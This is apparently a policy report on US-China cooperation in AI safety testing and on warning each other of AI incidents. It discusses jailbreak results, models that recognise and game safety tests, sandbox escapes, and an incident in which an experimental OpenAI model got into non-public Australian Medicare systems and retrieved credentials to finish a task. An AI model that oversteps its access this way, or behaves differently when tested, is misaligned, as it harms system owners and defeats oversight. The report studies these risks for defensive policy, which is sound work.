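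The method for testing ability seems reasonable and in some respects generous to the Chinese models. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with the settings Z.ai recommended and, for the mathematics tests, with Z.ai's own prompt, without which scores fell by 5% to 10%. It also checked its set-up by reproducing Z.ai's published results on two benchmarks. The American models, however, had their outer safeguards switched off, so their results show what American companies can build but overstate what an ordinary customer can use.

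Safeguards are much harder to compare. A hosted American model comes with protection around it, such as a separate program that reads requests and blocks dangerous ones. A downloaded model has only the refusals its developer trained into it. Z.ai described three layers of protection for GLM-5.3: screening requests, monitoring the model's work and training it to refuse. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the refusal training.

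CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without extra protection because a person who runs it privately would face none. That's a sound reason for a test of what a criminal could do. CAISI may even understate the danger, because it tested only what a user can achieve through prompts, and someone with a copy of the model can also remove its trained refusals. But the test is a poor measure of how careful Z.ai is compared with OpenAI, because it leaves out most of what Z.ai can do to protect customers of its own service. CAISI warned that tests through that service might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

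The GLM-5.2 report also makes it hard to tell whether its safeguard results are typical of Chinese models or of open-weight models, because the American models in those tests were all closed. CAISI's 2025 testing included gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, but NIST's summary gives only a combined figure for the American models. If an American open-weight model also answered most dangerous requests, that would suggest the risk comes from publishing weights rather than from a model being Chinese.

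Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, has a related objection to single headline figures for Kimi K3. In its tests, estimates of the model's safety changed several-fold depending on the hosting provider's filter, how the model's reasoning was treated and how the scenario was worded. The group has no record comparable to CAISI's, but its main point agrees with CAISI's warning about hosted services. CAISI's ability scores also vary, though by less. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24% in its joint report with the British later that month.

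Other critics think the tests are too lenient on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that the models' behaviour and security can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". One reason to take this seriously is that models can notice when they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that, within a few months, Chinese models went from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

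### What Chinese testers publish

Chinese institutions have also found serious weaknesses in Chinese models. In July 2025 CAICT, a research institute under China's industry ministry, published safety ratings for 15 models for writing code: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba and four from Zhipu (now Z.ai). It rated one model as a controllable risk, three as low risk, nine as medium and two as high, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*.

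CAICT anonymised most of its results. For instance, it reported that a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025 produced three times as much harmful content under attack, but didn't name the model. This fits CAISI's finding that DeepSeek's models were easy to jailbreak, though nobody outside CAICT can tell whether both findings concern the same model. CAICT relies on companies to register for its tests, and anonymity may encourage them to take part, whereas CAISI can name any model it downloads.

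Testers in both countries have examined DeepSeek R1. CAICT and Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, found that 6% of its reasoning processes touched on sensitive categories, and called this a new kind of "content security risk". Peking University researchers found that certain short prompts, and even random characters, could make the model reason endlessly. CAISI tested R1 for ability and its successor, R1-0528, for resistance to hijacking and jailbreaks. These results are compatible, because CAICT was worried about content appearing in the model's reasoning, while CAISI was worried about the model obeying malicious people. "Content security" can also include politics, so neither country's tests are purely about safety.

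The Shanghai AI Laboratory's 2025 assessment of about 20 Chinese and Western models comes closer to CAISI's approach because it covered models from both countries. A Chinese institution can study American open-weight models just as CAISI studies Chinese ones. To test the strongest American models, it would have to use a company's hosted service, and it couldn't ask for the versions CAISI gets, which lack the outer safeguards.

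### What the tests mean for a channel

A channel would add little to what CAISI already knows about the abilities of published Chinese models. CAISI could use it to learn more about things that a download doesn't contain, such as how Z.ai screens requests on its own service, what the company found during its two-week delay, and which models CAICT rated as high-risk.

The published tests also give specialists something specific to discuss. CAISI and Z.ai have both used ExploitBench, which is public, so they could look into any difference between their scores without exchanging a model or a secret test question.

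The greater difficulty is trust, because a Chinese tester could reasonably worry that an admission made to CAISI would be used against Chinese developers. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, NIST's announcement quoted Commerce Secretary Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CNAS cites CAISI's reports while urging the United States to "degrade China's AI developers".

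A separate report from CNAS, a think tank, recommended that the Commerce Department publish a security assessment within 72 hours of any major Chinese release. In an introduction to a translation, which Huxiu (2026) republished, the Chinese journal 文化纵横 described the alleged threats as material for lobbying the American government to suppress China. The journal was criticising CNAS rather than CAISI, but CAISI would be the obvious body to write such assessments.

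CAISI's best evidence against the charge of bias is the GLM-5.2 report, which found that a Chinese model resisted every public hijacking attack. CAISI could strengthen its case without Beijing's agreement by including an American open-weight model in every safeguard test, and by testing Chinese models through their developers' services as well as testing downloaded copies.

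## What could the two sides share, and what would it give away?

American and Chinese testers could exchange definitions, published methods and results on public models at little risk. Both sides have good reason to withhold their biology and hacking test questions and, for now, their results on unreleased models. The hardest choices concern testing practice, because explaining how to bring out a model's full abilities also teaches people how to bring out the harmful ones.

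### What officials have put on the agenda

Bessent's agenda widened during 2026. In May, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported that the two countries would set up a protocol of best practices to stop non-state actors from exploiting the strongest models. By November, Bessent had added pre-release model testing.

"Best practices" could mean a public written guide or a demonstration of how a team gets past a model's refusals. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) describes the exchange only as a government plan. AsiaOne's report on Bessent's interview after the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention testing. Trump used the Shenzhen summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*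 (2026), but exchanging test methods wouldn't impose any binding rules.

The Chinese topics for November began with the grading of risks. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua's CISS also called for regular discussions between officials and technical experts. The Chinese agenda thus starts with definitions, which complement the tests that come first on the American agenda, since testers can't compare results until they agree on what they are measuring.

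### How risky is it to cooperate with a rival?

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) sets out four ways joint work on AI safety could harm a country.

- It could make AI more capable everywhere. Training models on people's ratings of their answers, for example, made them safer but also more useful.
- It could help the rival more than it helps the country that shares.
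- It could expose secrets that have nothing to do with AI. To estimate what an AI-led cyberattack would do to a power grid, researchers need to know the grid's weak points.
- It could give the rival a chance to do damage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

They then rated four areas of research against these risks. "Protocols" are written procedures and best practices, such as a common definition of an AI incident. "Verification" covers ways to confirm a claim about an AI system, and "infrastructure" means shared computers and software.

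| Area | Makes AI more capable everywhere | Helps the rival more | Exposes other secrets | Opening for damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

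Bucknall and colleagues concluded that protocols and verification are the best areas for rivals to cooperate on, but that governments needn't avoid the other two. No risk in the table is greater than moderate.

The ratings are based on argument and historical examples rather than measurement. They cover only risks, because the paper leaves the benefits of each area to later research. A government that relied on the table alone might therefore choose a safe exchange from which neither side learned anything.

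The paper is also from April 2025, before models became as good at hacking as Claude Mythos. It treats work on danger thresholds as part of protocols, the area it rates safest. Fourteen months later, Trump's executive order put the American thresholds for hacking ability into a classified process. Governments often classify more than they need to, so the order doesn't prove the rating wrong, but an American official could no longer treat hacking thresholds as an easy subject.

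"Evaluations" is a broad category that covers tests of whether a model invents facts and whether it can explain nerve agents. Bucknall and colleagues make this point and suggest false or biased content as a less sensitive subject. This subject suits the United States and China less well than most pairs of countries, because CAISI has already measured how often Chinese models repeat party narratives. Testers would do better to begin with reliability, such as whether a model writes faulty code for a water plant.

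*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a short list of topics that includes reliability, hacking and weapons. It puts more weight on evaluations than the 2025 paper did, and recommends making testing protocols and red-teaming before release a central part of the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander think each side should explain what it has found useful, without negotiating or making its own conduct depend on the other's.

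This approach needs no inspectors, and a failed meeting would do little harm. But nothing obliges either side to share as much as it learns. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials argued that safety talks would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials could expect to learn the same about the United States. CAISI could learn the most in subjects where Chinese institutions have unpublished knowledge, but would risk giving away the most where its own skills are ahead.

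### Nine things to exchange

The table uses finer categories than the paper's four areas, which makes the choices easier to judge. They run roughly from least to most sensitive, except that verification research ranges from harmless theory to inspections of data centres.

| Item | Gain for the giver | Gain for the receiver | Harm if misused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary and risk categories | Others understand its warnings | Reads the giver's reports correctly | Very little, though wording can favour one side's standards |
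| Published test methods | More results to compare with its own | A working test at low cost | Developers train models to score well |
| Testing practice and settings | Outsiders find its mistakes | More complete measurements | Skill at drawing out dangerous abilities |
| Danger thresholds | Its alarms are easier to believe | Knows when the other side will react | Developers aim to stay just below the line |
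| Results on public models | An independent check | Learns of faults it missed | Criminals learn which model to use |
| Safeguard designs | Fewer dangerous foreign models | Protection without the research costs | Attackers learn how to get round them |
| Results on unreleased models | The other side can repair weak software in time | Time to prepare | Reveals the pace of secret work |
| Biology or hacking questions | Expert criticism of its questions | A ready-made test | Help with weapons and attacks |
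| Research on verifying agreements | A method its rival may trust | The same | Hidden backdoors and exposed data centres |

### Vocabulary and published methods

In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, rejected arms control as a framework for the talks and suggested standards, principles and guidelines instead. Specialists could begin by matching TC260's five grades of risk with the dangers in CAISI's mission. They would find that some words have no exact match, such as *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security", and this would be useful to know.

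Sharing definitions carries some risk because they can turn into standards. Bucknall and colleagues note that states and companies have often used standards bodies to advance their own interests. CAISI has orders to secure American dominance of international AI standards, and TC260 writes China's own, so each would have a motive to push its own wording. They could reduce the problem by compiling a glossary that records both sides' meanings without choosing between them.

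Published test methods give away little because Chinese laboratories can already read them and follow them without permission. In July 2026 the institutes' network, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, issued the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, a guide to automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. The guide covers how to design, code and run a test, how to search for errors, and capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can.

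If Bessent's "best practices" meant written guides, exchanging them would be safe but would add little. The two sides would learn more by telling each other which steps went wrong in practice and which choices changed the score, because guides leave these out.

A published test also gives developers a target. They may train a model on similar questions until its score rises, whether or not the model has improved in other ways. Bucknall and colleagues point out that this can be useful if the test measures safety. Publishing a test of a dangerous ability is worse, because someone who wants a model with that ability can use the score to track progress.

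### Testing practice and settings

Two teams could discover that their settings differ by comparing results on the same tasks. In an invented example, CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory give the same open-weight model the same 200 tasks. CAISI records 62 successes (31%) and the Shanghai team records 78 (39%).

Suppose first that they share only their totals. Together they recorded 140 successes in 400 attempts, or 35%. If both teams were measuring the same thing, the difference between their success rates would have a standard error of √(0.35 × 0.65 × 2/200), or about 4.8 percentage points. The gap of 8 points is about 1.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 9% of the time, so the teams can't rule it out.

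Now suppose that they compare results task by task. Both teams solved 54 tasks and both failed 114. The Shanghai team alone solved 24, and CAISI alone solved 8. If their settings were equivalent, each of these 32 tasks would be equally likely to fall either way, and the teams would expect a split of about 16 to 16. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even:

(24 − 8)² / (24 + 8) = 256 / 32 = 8.0

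Chance alone would produce a value this large only about 0.5% of the time (p ≈ 0.005). The gap is almost certainly real, so the two set-ups must differ in the prompt, the tools, the number of tries or the scoring rule.

The task-by-task comparison works better because some tasks are much harder than others. That variation adds uncertainty when the teams compare totals, but it cancels out when they compare results on the same task. With totals alone, each team would need about 570 tasks to be equally sure of a gap of this size.

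The detailed results also reveal more about the test. If the tasks were hacking exercises, the list of 24 would identify attacks that the model can carry out only when somebody sets it up well. CAISI or a criminal could use the list to find the better settings. To limit the exposure, one team can send its list with tasks identified by number instead of description, and the other can reply with just the two counts. They would then know that their settings differ before either had explained how it gets a model to perform.

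That explanation is the most sensitive part. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", a trick that greatly improved performance on many tasks. Developers later built it into some reasoning models. A tester who finds another such trick while measuring hacking ability will also have found a way to make every similar model better at hacking.

#### What the joint exercises have taught

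Members of the institutes' network have already compared settings on real models. In the 2024 pilot, American, British and Singaporean specialists met weekly and wrote down their choices, according to NIST. These included the limit on answer length and the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are (at zero, the model always picks the most probable output). They also ran the model on two software platforms, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, to see what lessons from each could apply to the other.

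The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that good models probably already scored close to the maximum on at least two of the pilot's three benchmarks. It used them anyway because it wanted to learn how to test together, not to assess the model. American and Chinese testers could also use such benchmarks, since even an easy test shows whether their methods agree.

Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The exercise's report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), lists nine participants, not including the United States. The subject would suit Americans and Chinese well, because a safeguard that works in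 English may fail in Chinese and neither side is expert in both languages.

In July 2025 the network moved on to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Britain led the part on cybersecurity, and Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) describes Singapore's part, in which two models acted as agents in nine languages and two others judged their behaviour. People then marked the same behaviour and could consult the models' judgements. This was quicker than marking from scratch, but it may have pulled the human marks towards the models'.

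The participants cared more about the method than the scores, but they noticed that agents could mishandle sensitive data even when nobody was attacking them. Singapore and South Korea followed this up by themselves in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026). They gave agents 12 routine tasks, such as onboarding a new employee, and checked for five types of leak. For example, an agent might fail to recognise a password as sensitive or send internal information to an outsider. Each institute contributed scenarios, scoring rules and the software through which the model used its tools.

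The Singaporean and Korean project is the best existing example for CAISI and a Chinese partner to follow. It involved only two institutes, used tasks from ordinary office work, and had each side contribute something of its own. But those two countries are on good terms. Two rivals would both need to check the shared software, because Bucknall and colleagues worry that this sort of software could hide a backdoor.

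American participation has been declining. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that the United States took no part in the network's third exercise, and the paper found no later exercise that the network had published. CAISI still tests with the British, but an official who proposed a joint exercise with China would have to explain why CAISI had stayed out of one with American allies.

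#### Tests for loss of control

According to China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested that technical exchanges could cover how to evaluate the risk of losing control of AI and how to test a model that behaves differently once it recognises a test. He also asked how to build a sandbox, a closed environment for testing a model, that the model cannot escape.

Test environment escapes and other testing incidents are good subjects to share because both countries have the problem and neither gains from the other's failure. TC260 has described models that broke out of their test environments, and CAISI has published advice on incidents during testing. Testers should be more careful about explaining how they disguise a test as a real situation. If the explanation reached a developer's training data, future models could learn to recognise the disguise, and the test would stop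 working for everyone.

### Danger thresholds

CAISI might decide, for example, to raise an alarm if novices who use a model complete a risky laboratory step twice as often as novices who don't. Chinese testers who knew this threshold would understand what a later alarm meant. They would also know how much risk Washington was prepared to accept, and a developer could train a model to stay just below the threshold.

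American secrecy currently rules out this exchange for hacking. There is more room for it in biology, because NIST has published its draft on measuring uplift and invited comments. A Chinese institution could submit comments without an agreement. The two sides could discuss how to measure the gap in performance between novices with and without a model, and set the exact alarm level later.

Beijing's position is unclear too, because only the English version of CnAISDA's launch text mentions thresholds. CAISI's staff would need to find out which version their counterparts were authorised to discuss.

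### Results on public models

CAISI already publishes much of what it finds about Chinese open-weight models. An exchange would add full test settings, task-by-task results and examples of failure, which would let the other side check the findings and let the developer fix the model.

Test results also help attackers. A criminal can use the scores to choose a model, then type in the jailbreak behind its score. Testers could send the jailbreak privately to the developer and publish the score later, as security researchers usually do with software flaws. This helps less with open-weight models, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

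The side sharing information may also have commercial reasons to hold back. For example, companies might stop registering for CAICT's mostly anonymous tests if CAICT passed their names to CAISI. Rival companies find such cooperation hard even within one country. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI came close to an agreement in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but didn't reach one.

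Kyle Chan of Brookings has proposed "selective sharing", in which the two sides start with limited or already public information and gradually add to it. Chan was discussing AI incidents, but the idea suits test results equally well. A first exchange could cover one model and one public benchmark, such as ExploitBench.

### Safeguard designs

Nuclear weapons provide the strongest historical case for sharing safeguards with a rival. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues explain that this was possible because both countries clearly benefited and the early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons.

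The same reasoning applies to a filter that blocks requests for help making a virus. If an American method made Chinese models safer, Americans would benefit, because criminals in any country can use those models. The comparison with warheads is weaker in one respect, because a government keeps its warheads under guard, but nobody can stop people from removing the safeguards on a model they have downloaded.

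MacCarthy and Schonander therefore call the security of open models an unsolved technical problem and think the two countries should work on it together. They warn the United States not to use the talks to press China to stop publishing its models, because Beijing would see that as an attempt to hold back its industry. Their case for joint work is good, because both Z.ai and OpenAI publish open-weight models and would benefit from a way to train refusals that survive attempts to remove them.

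Testers could share how well each type of filter resists each type of attack. They should keep back the exact content of a working filter, because an attacker with a copy could practise against it until an attack got through. Bucknall and colleagues think evaluating the systems that monitor a model carries less risk than evaluating the model itself.

Protecting models from theft is close to the subject Bessent raised in May. The paper proposes common standards for protecting model weights, much like the cryptographic standards that countries share, with each developer keeping its own measures secret. The two countries' interests don't match well here, because American officials worry about China itself obtaining American models, and the leading Chinese developers have less to protect since they publish most of their weights.

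### Unreleased models and secret questions

MacCarthy and Schonander would keep Chinese access to American models off the agenda, and they quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls it "politically radioactive". Anthropic gave Mythos to about 150 organisations in 15 countries to help them strengthen their systems, but none were in China. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused a Chinese think tank's request for access.

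Sharing test results is less sensitive than sharing access to a model. CAISI could in principle tell Chinese testers that an unreleased model finds flaws in a certain kind of software, so that Chinese banks could repair theirs before similar models spread. American banks that deal with those banks would be safer too. But the message would reveal how far ahead an American company was and point to software that Chinese hackers could attack before others repaired it. CAISI would need the developer's consent, and American law might forbid the message anyway. For now, both governments are likely to keep such results to themselves.

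Questions from biology and hacking tests would do the most harm if they leaked. A good set includes correct answers, which could help somebody make a weapon. A developer could also train a model on the questions, by accident or on purpose, and the test would then measure memory instead of ability. The institution that shared the questions would get expert criticism of them, but it could get most of that in its own country.

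Secure environments that keep test data private during an evaluation may offer a way round the problem, and Bucknall and colleagues point to early demonstrations of them. In principle, one side could put its model there and the other its questions, and both would receive only the score. But each would have to trust the hardware and software, and neither government is likely to trust equipment that the other chose. In the meantime, testers can exchange a list of topics and a few harmless sample questions in the same format as the real ones.

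### Research on verifying agreements

Verification research looks for ways to confirm claims about AI systems. For example, verification would check a developer's claim that it trained a model on a particular set of data, while an evaluation would try to find out what data the developer used. This difference explains most of the low risk ratings, because the parties can limit verification to facts that both already know.

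Researchers could work together on proofs that audit results were reported accurately, methods for checking how much computing power a developer used, or marks that identify AI-generated media. Sharing the theory reveals little. The risk grows when the theory is turned into equipment, since an inspector who counts chips in a data centre may also see how the building is protected. A rival that helps design the equipment might also hide a flaw in it and later use that flaw to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws.

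One precedent is the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly over their territory to take pictures. The aircraft could carry only certified sensors with an agreed resolution, and the country being photographed could inspect the plane first or supply one of its own. During the Cold War, American and Soviet specialists also worked together on methods for verifying nuclear agreements, which helped arms control progress.

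The Chinese side has shown some interest. The Safe AI Forum presented its verification research to CnAISDA's experts in March 2026, so the idea has reached the relevant people in China. But the Forum has a stake in verification, and Siddiqui, one of the paper's two lead authors, worked there when the paper appeared.

The two countries have no agreement to verify, which is the objection to starting with verification. Lewis argued that they see the risks differently and lack the data that arms control talks would need, and Trump doesn't want limits on American AI. Specialists could still start work on verification tools now, because the tools will take years to develop and a government that later wants a treaty will need them immediately. But CAISI has only about $10 million a year, and comparing settings on a public model would give it something useful much sooner.

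## How would one side warn the other of an AI incident?

Washington and Beijing have formally promised to warn each other of AI incidents but have published almost nothing about how they would do it. Lim and Kok reported that the American proposal of 20 September covered incidents that could threaten national security, and that Bessent didn't explain how the system would work. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, added that the proposal did not include chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet accepted it. Beijing agreed within a week, but neither government has since defined an incident.

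In November, according to EconoTimes' paraphrase, Bessent described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other quickly of a serious incident involving "its SI models". If "its" refers to the government sending the warning, the channel would cover an American warning about an American model, but not one about a Chinese or third-country model. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, describes a hypothetical case in which a leading laboratory in a third country has trained a very advanced system, which starts amassing resources on stock markets and trying to reach critical infrastructure. China learns of it first and wants to call Washington.

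The Chinese negotiators had planned to settle the rules for reporting in November. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua told Lim and Kok that named contacts, classes of incident and emergency procedures would help both sides establish facts and intentions early in a crisis. Neither government has announced any of these. According to an EconoTimes summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argued that one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack if the two lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond.

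American politics also limits how demanding the rules can be. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. A modest scheme has a better chance, and *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, favours a "lightweight, but formalized" system of notices, which it considers relatively achievable.

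### Who would answer?

*Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) examines the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center as a possible template. The center grew out of a 1987 US-Soviet agreement and exchanges short, formatted notices about arms control agreements with its Russian counterpart around the clock. Al-Sayed, a scientist at the American advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, thinks agreeing on such a format would force governments to work out technical and organisational details in advance.

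CAISI is too small to run a round-the-clock desk. Staffing one seat at all hours takes 168 hours of work a week, or at least five full-time people after allowing for leave and illness. At $250,000 each, they would cost $1.25 million a year, an eighth of CAISI's budget, and would spend most of their time waiting. An existing watch centre could receive the messages more cheaply, with a CAISI specialist on call. In China, the national computer emergency team, CNCERT, could receive them and call in the Shanghai AI Laboratory for questions about a model's behaviour. CnAISDA has no staff for either job, but it could supply a list of experts.

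### The Medicare case

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model without the full safeguards of its public products. One task was to find government spending per person on skin-condition medicines in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figure and got into non-public parts of a statistics service for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. According to OpenAI's statement in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model ran commands and retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, but no individual patient records. OpenAI apologised for the access and for how it handled the incident in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026).

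Emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament show how the time was spent. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since the access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The model enters the service | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
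| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, the responsible agency, notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute know | 92 |

OpenAI accounted for 83 of the 92 days. A channel between governments could have shortened only the last nine, unless OpenAI had told an American agency sooner. Australia's AI Safety Institute was among the last to hear, so CAISI shouldn't assume it would learn of a Chinese warning unless the procedure named CAISI as a recipient.

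Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "obviously unacceptable", according to Gulf News' *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026). OpenAI admitted on 6 October that it had handled the incident badly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026). Australia is an American ally, and a Chinese ministry that received the same email, three months late, would have had much less reason to believe the breach was an accident.

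### From detection to follow-up

Suppose an OpenAI model did the same thing to a Chinese province's health statistics. A warning would have to pass through seven steps, and specialists and politicians would do different work at each.

| Step | Work for CAISI or a Chinese technical body | Work for a political office |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Little, since the company or the victim usually notices first | None |
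| Confirmation | Establish what happened and whether it has stopped | None |
| Decision to notify | Advise on severity and certainty | Decide |
| Message | Write the technical part | Approve statements about intent |
| Authentication | Check details that only the sender could know | Name the contacts in advance |
| Reply | Examine and repair the affected system | Decide whether to accept the explanation |
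| Follow-up | Correct the account and compare causes | Decide on any further response |

OpenAI found the Australian incident because the Hugging Face break-in in July prompted it to review earlier training and testing. In the Chinese case, the province might notice first. Beijing would then need to ask Washington whether an American model was responsible, so the channel should carry questions as well as warnings.

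To confirm the incident, CAISI would ask OpenAI for its logs, which CAISI has no power to demand, and might rerun the model in a closed environment. It would need to find out whether the access happened, whether it was still going on, and whether a person had ordered it. A full investigation could take weeks, so CAISI should recommend a first notice as soon as it is confident that the access happened.

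The decision to notify China belongs to a political office because the warning would reveal an American company's mistake and a security flaw in a Chinese government server that American intelligence might prefer to exploit. An argument during an emergency over whether to send it could take days. The White House could avoid that delay by approving certain kinds of notice in advance, so that a duty officer could send them without asking.

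**The message.** OpenAI's first email to Services Australia was a reasonable start. It described in outline how the model got in and what it read, and it offered a briefing. But it also reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, while the company's later statement lists credentials among the things retrieved. A first notice should therefore separate confirmed facts from provisional ones. It would need to cover:

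- the affected system and the time of the access;
- what the model did, and whether it has stopped;
- whether anyone ordered it;
- what the sender wants the receiver to do;
- what remains uncertain, and when the next message will come.

The two sides also need to agree on a format for the time of the incident. Albanese dated the Medicare access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*, while Information Age's timeline has 19 June. Both can be right, because early morning on the 19th in eastern Australia was still the 18th in California. The message can leave out the model's name and design, which the province doesn't need to repair its server.

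Beijing would first have to know that the message came from the American government. The two sides could exchange digital keys beforehand, so that each can check the other's signature on a message. A signature proves who sent a warning but not that the warning is true, so the receiver also needs a detail it can check. The model in Australia created a small test file on the server. If it had left such a file on a Chinese server, the American message could give the file's name and contents, and CNCERT could look for it within minutes. Finding the file would show that the sender knew about this intrusion, but not that the intrusion was an accident.

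The receiver should quickly confirm that the message has arrived and that specialists are checking it, which doesn't commit Beijing to anything. CNCERT can then fix the vulnerability and look for other damage while political leaders decide whether to believe the American explanation and hold back any countermeasures.

In the follow-up to a warning, the sender corrects its first account as it learns more, and specialists from both sides discuss what went wrong. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing dialogue informed by the two militaries' regular talks about safety at sea. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them. A review of past incidents fits that description well, and CAISI could handle the follow-up without overnight staff.

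In some emergencies, leaders or military commanders would have to talk before testers could investigate. American and Chinese experts warned in September that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked, according to AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). Al-Sayed notes that the 2022 US nuclear policy review leaves open a nuclear response to some non-nuclear attacks. The American and Chinese experts proposed a hotline for incidents with autonomous AI, and also proposed putting nuclear systems off limits and keeping consequential cyberattacks under human control, as The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reported. Those two limits would help more than a faster hotline because they would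 reduce the number of emergencies that depended on a message arriving in time.

### What should count as an incident?

The governments could base the threshold for reporting an incident on the harm an AI system has done, the ability it has shown, the loss of control over it, or its effects across a border. Whether the Medicare case would have to be reported depends on which of these they choose.

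| Threshold | Does the Medicare case qualify? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Probably not, since the model took no patient records | Misses near-accidents and comes late |
| Capability shown | Perhaps, since it got in without an account or password | Many routine test results would qualify too |
| Loss of control | Only under a broad definition | The two sides have no agreed definition |
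| Spread across borders | Yes | Harmless web traffic also crosses borders |

A capability threshold would be the hardest to use. Models now find software flaws so often that the two governments could send each other a notice with every major release, and the American thresholds for hacking ability are classified. Results of that kind belong in an ordinary exchange between testers. The model plainly did things that OpenAI hadn't authorised, but a strict definition of loss of control would exclude the incident, because OpenAI found no evidence that the model had kept ongoing access and has not reported that it resisted being stopped.

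The original American standard, a threat to national security, might also exclude it, since average spending on skin medicines is not a military secret. Yet an American model running commands on a Chinese ministry's server would look like espionage to the people who found it, whatever files it opened. The threshold for reporting should therefore depend partly on how the incident will look to the other side. A workable rule would be to report any unauthorised entry by an AI model into the other country's government systems or critical infrastructure, regardless of the damage. Governments could also agree to report any AI system that its operators can't stop, wherever it is.

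OpenAI's review found activity at three other Australian bodies, which shows where the first rule would need more detail. At a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales, the model used credentials supplied by the public website. At Victoria's health department, agents used an exposed access key, and OpenAI considers it unclear how much of the information should have been accessible. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, attempts to get past access controls failed. Only the Medicare case is clearly an unauthorised entry. American and Chinese specialists could work through these four cases together, without disclosing anything secret, and see whether they would report the same ones.

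### Reasons to stay silent, and reasons to doubt a warning

A government that reports an AI accident tells its rival that one of its own companies lost control of a model, and the rival may publicly use this against it. That is a good reason not to report accidents that stayed within a company's own computers. The reason is weaker once a model has entered the other country's systems, because the victim may find the traces anyway and will then wonder why nobody warned it.

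A warning can also be false. An intelligence agency could break into a server and have its government blame a runaway model. The test-file check wouldn't catch this, since the agency would know about the file too. If the warning came from Washington, CNCERT could ask for the model's logs and compare them with its own. Convincingly forging a history of thousands of steps is harder than writing a short denial. But Washington might refuse to hand over the logs, so Beijing sometimes couldn't be sure whether the warning was true.

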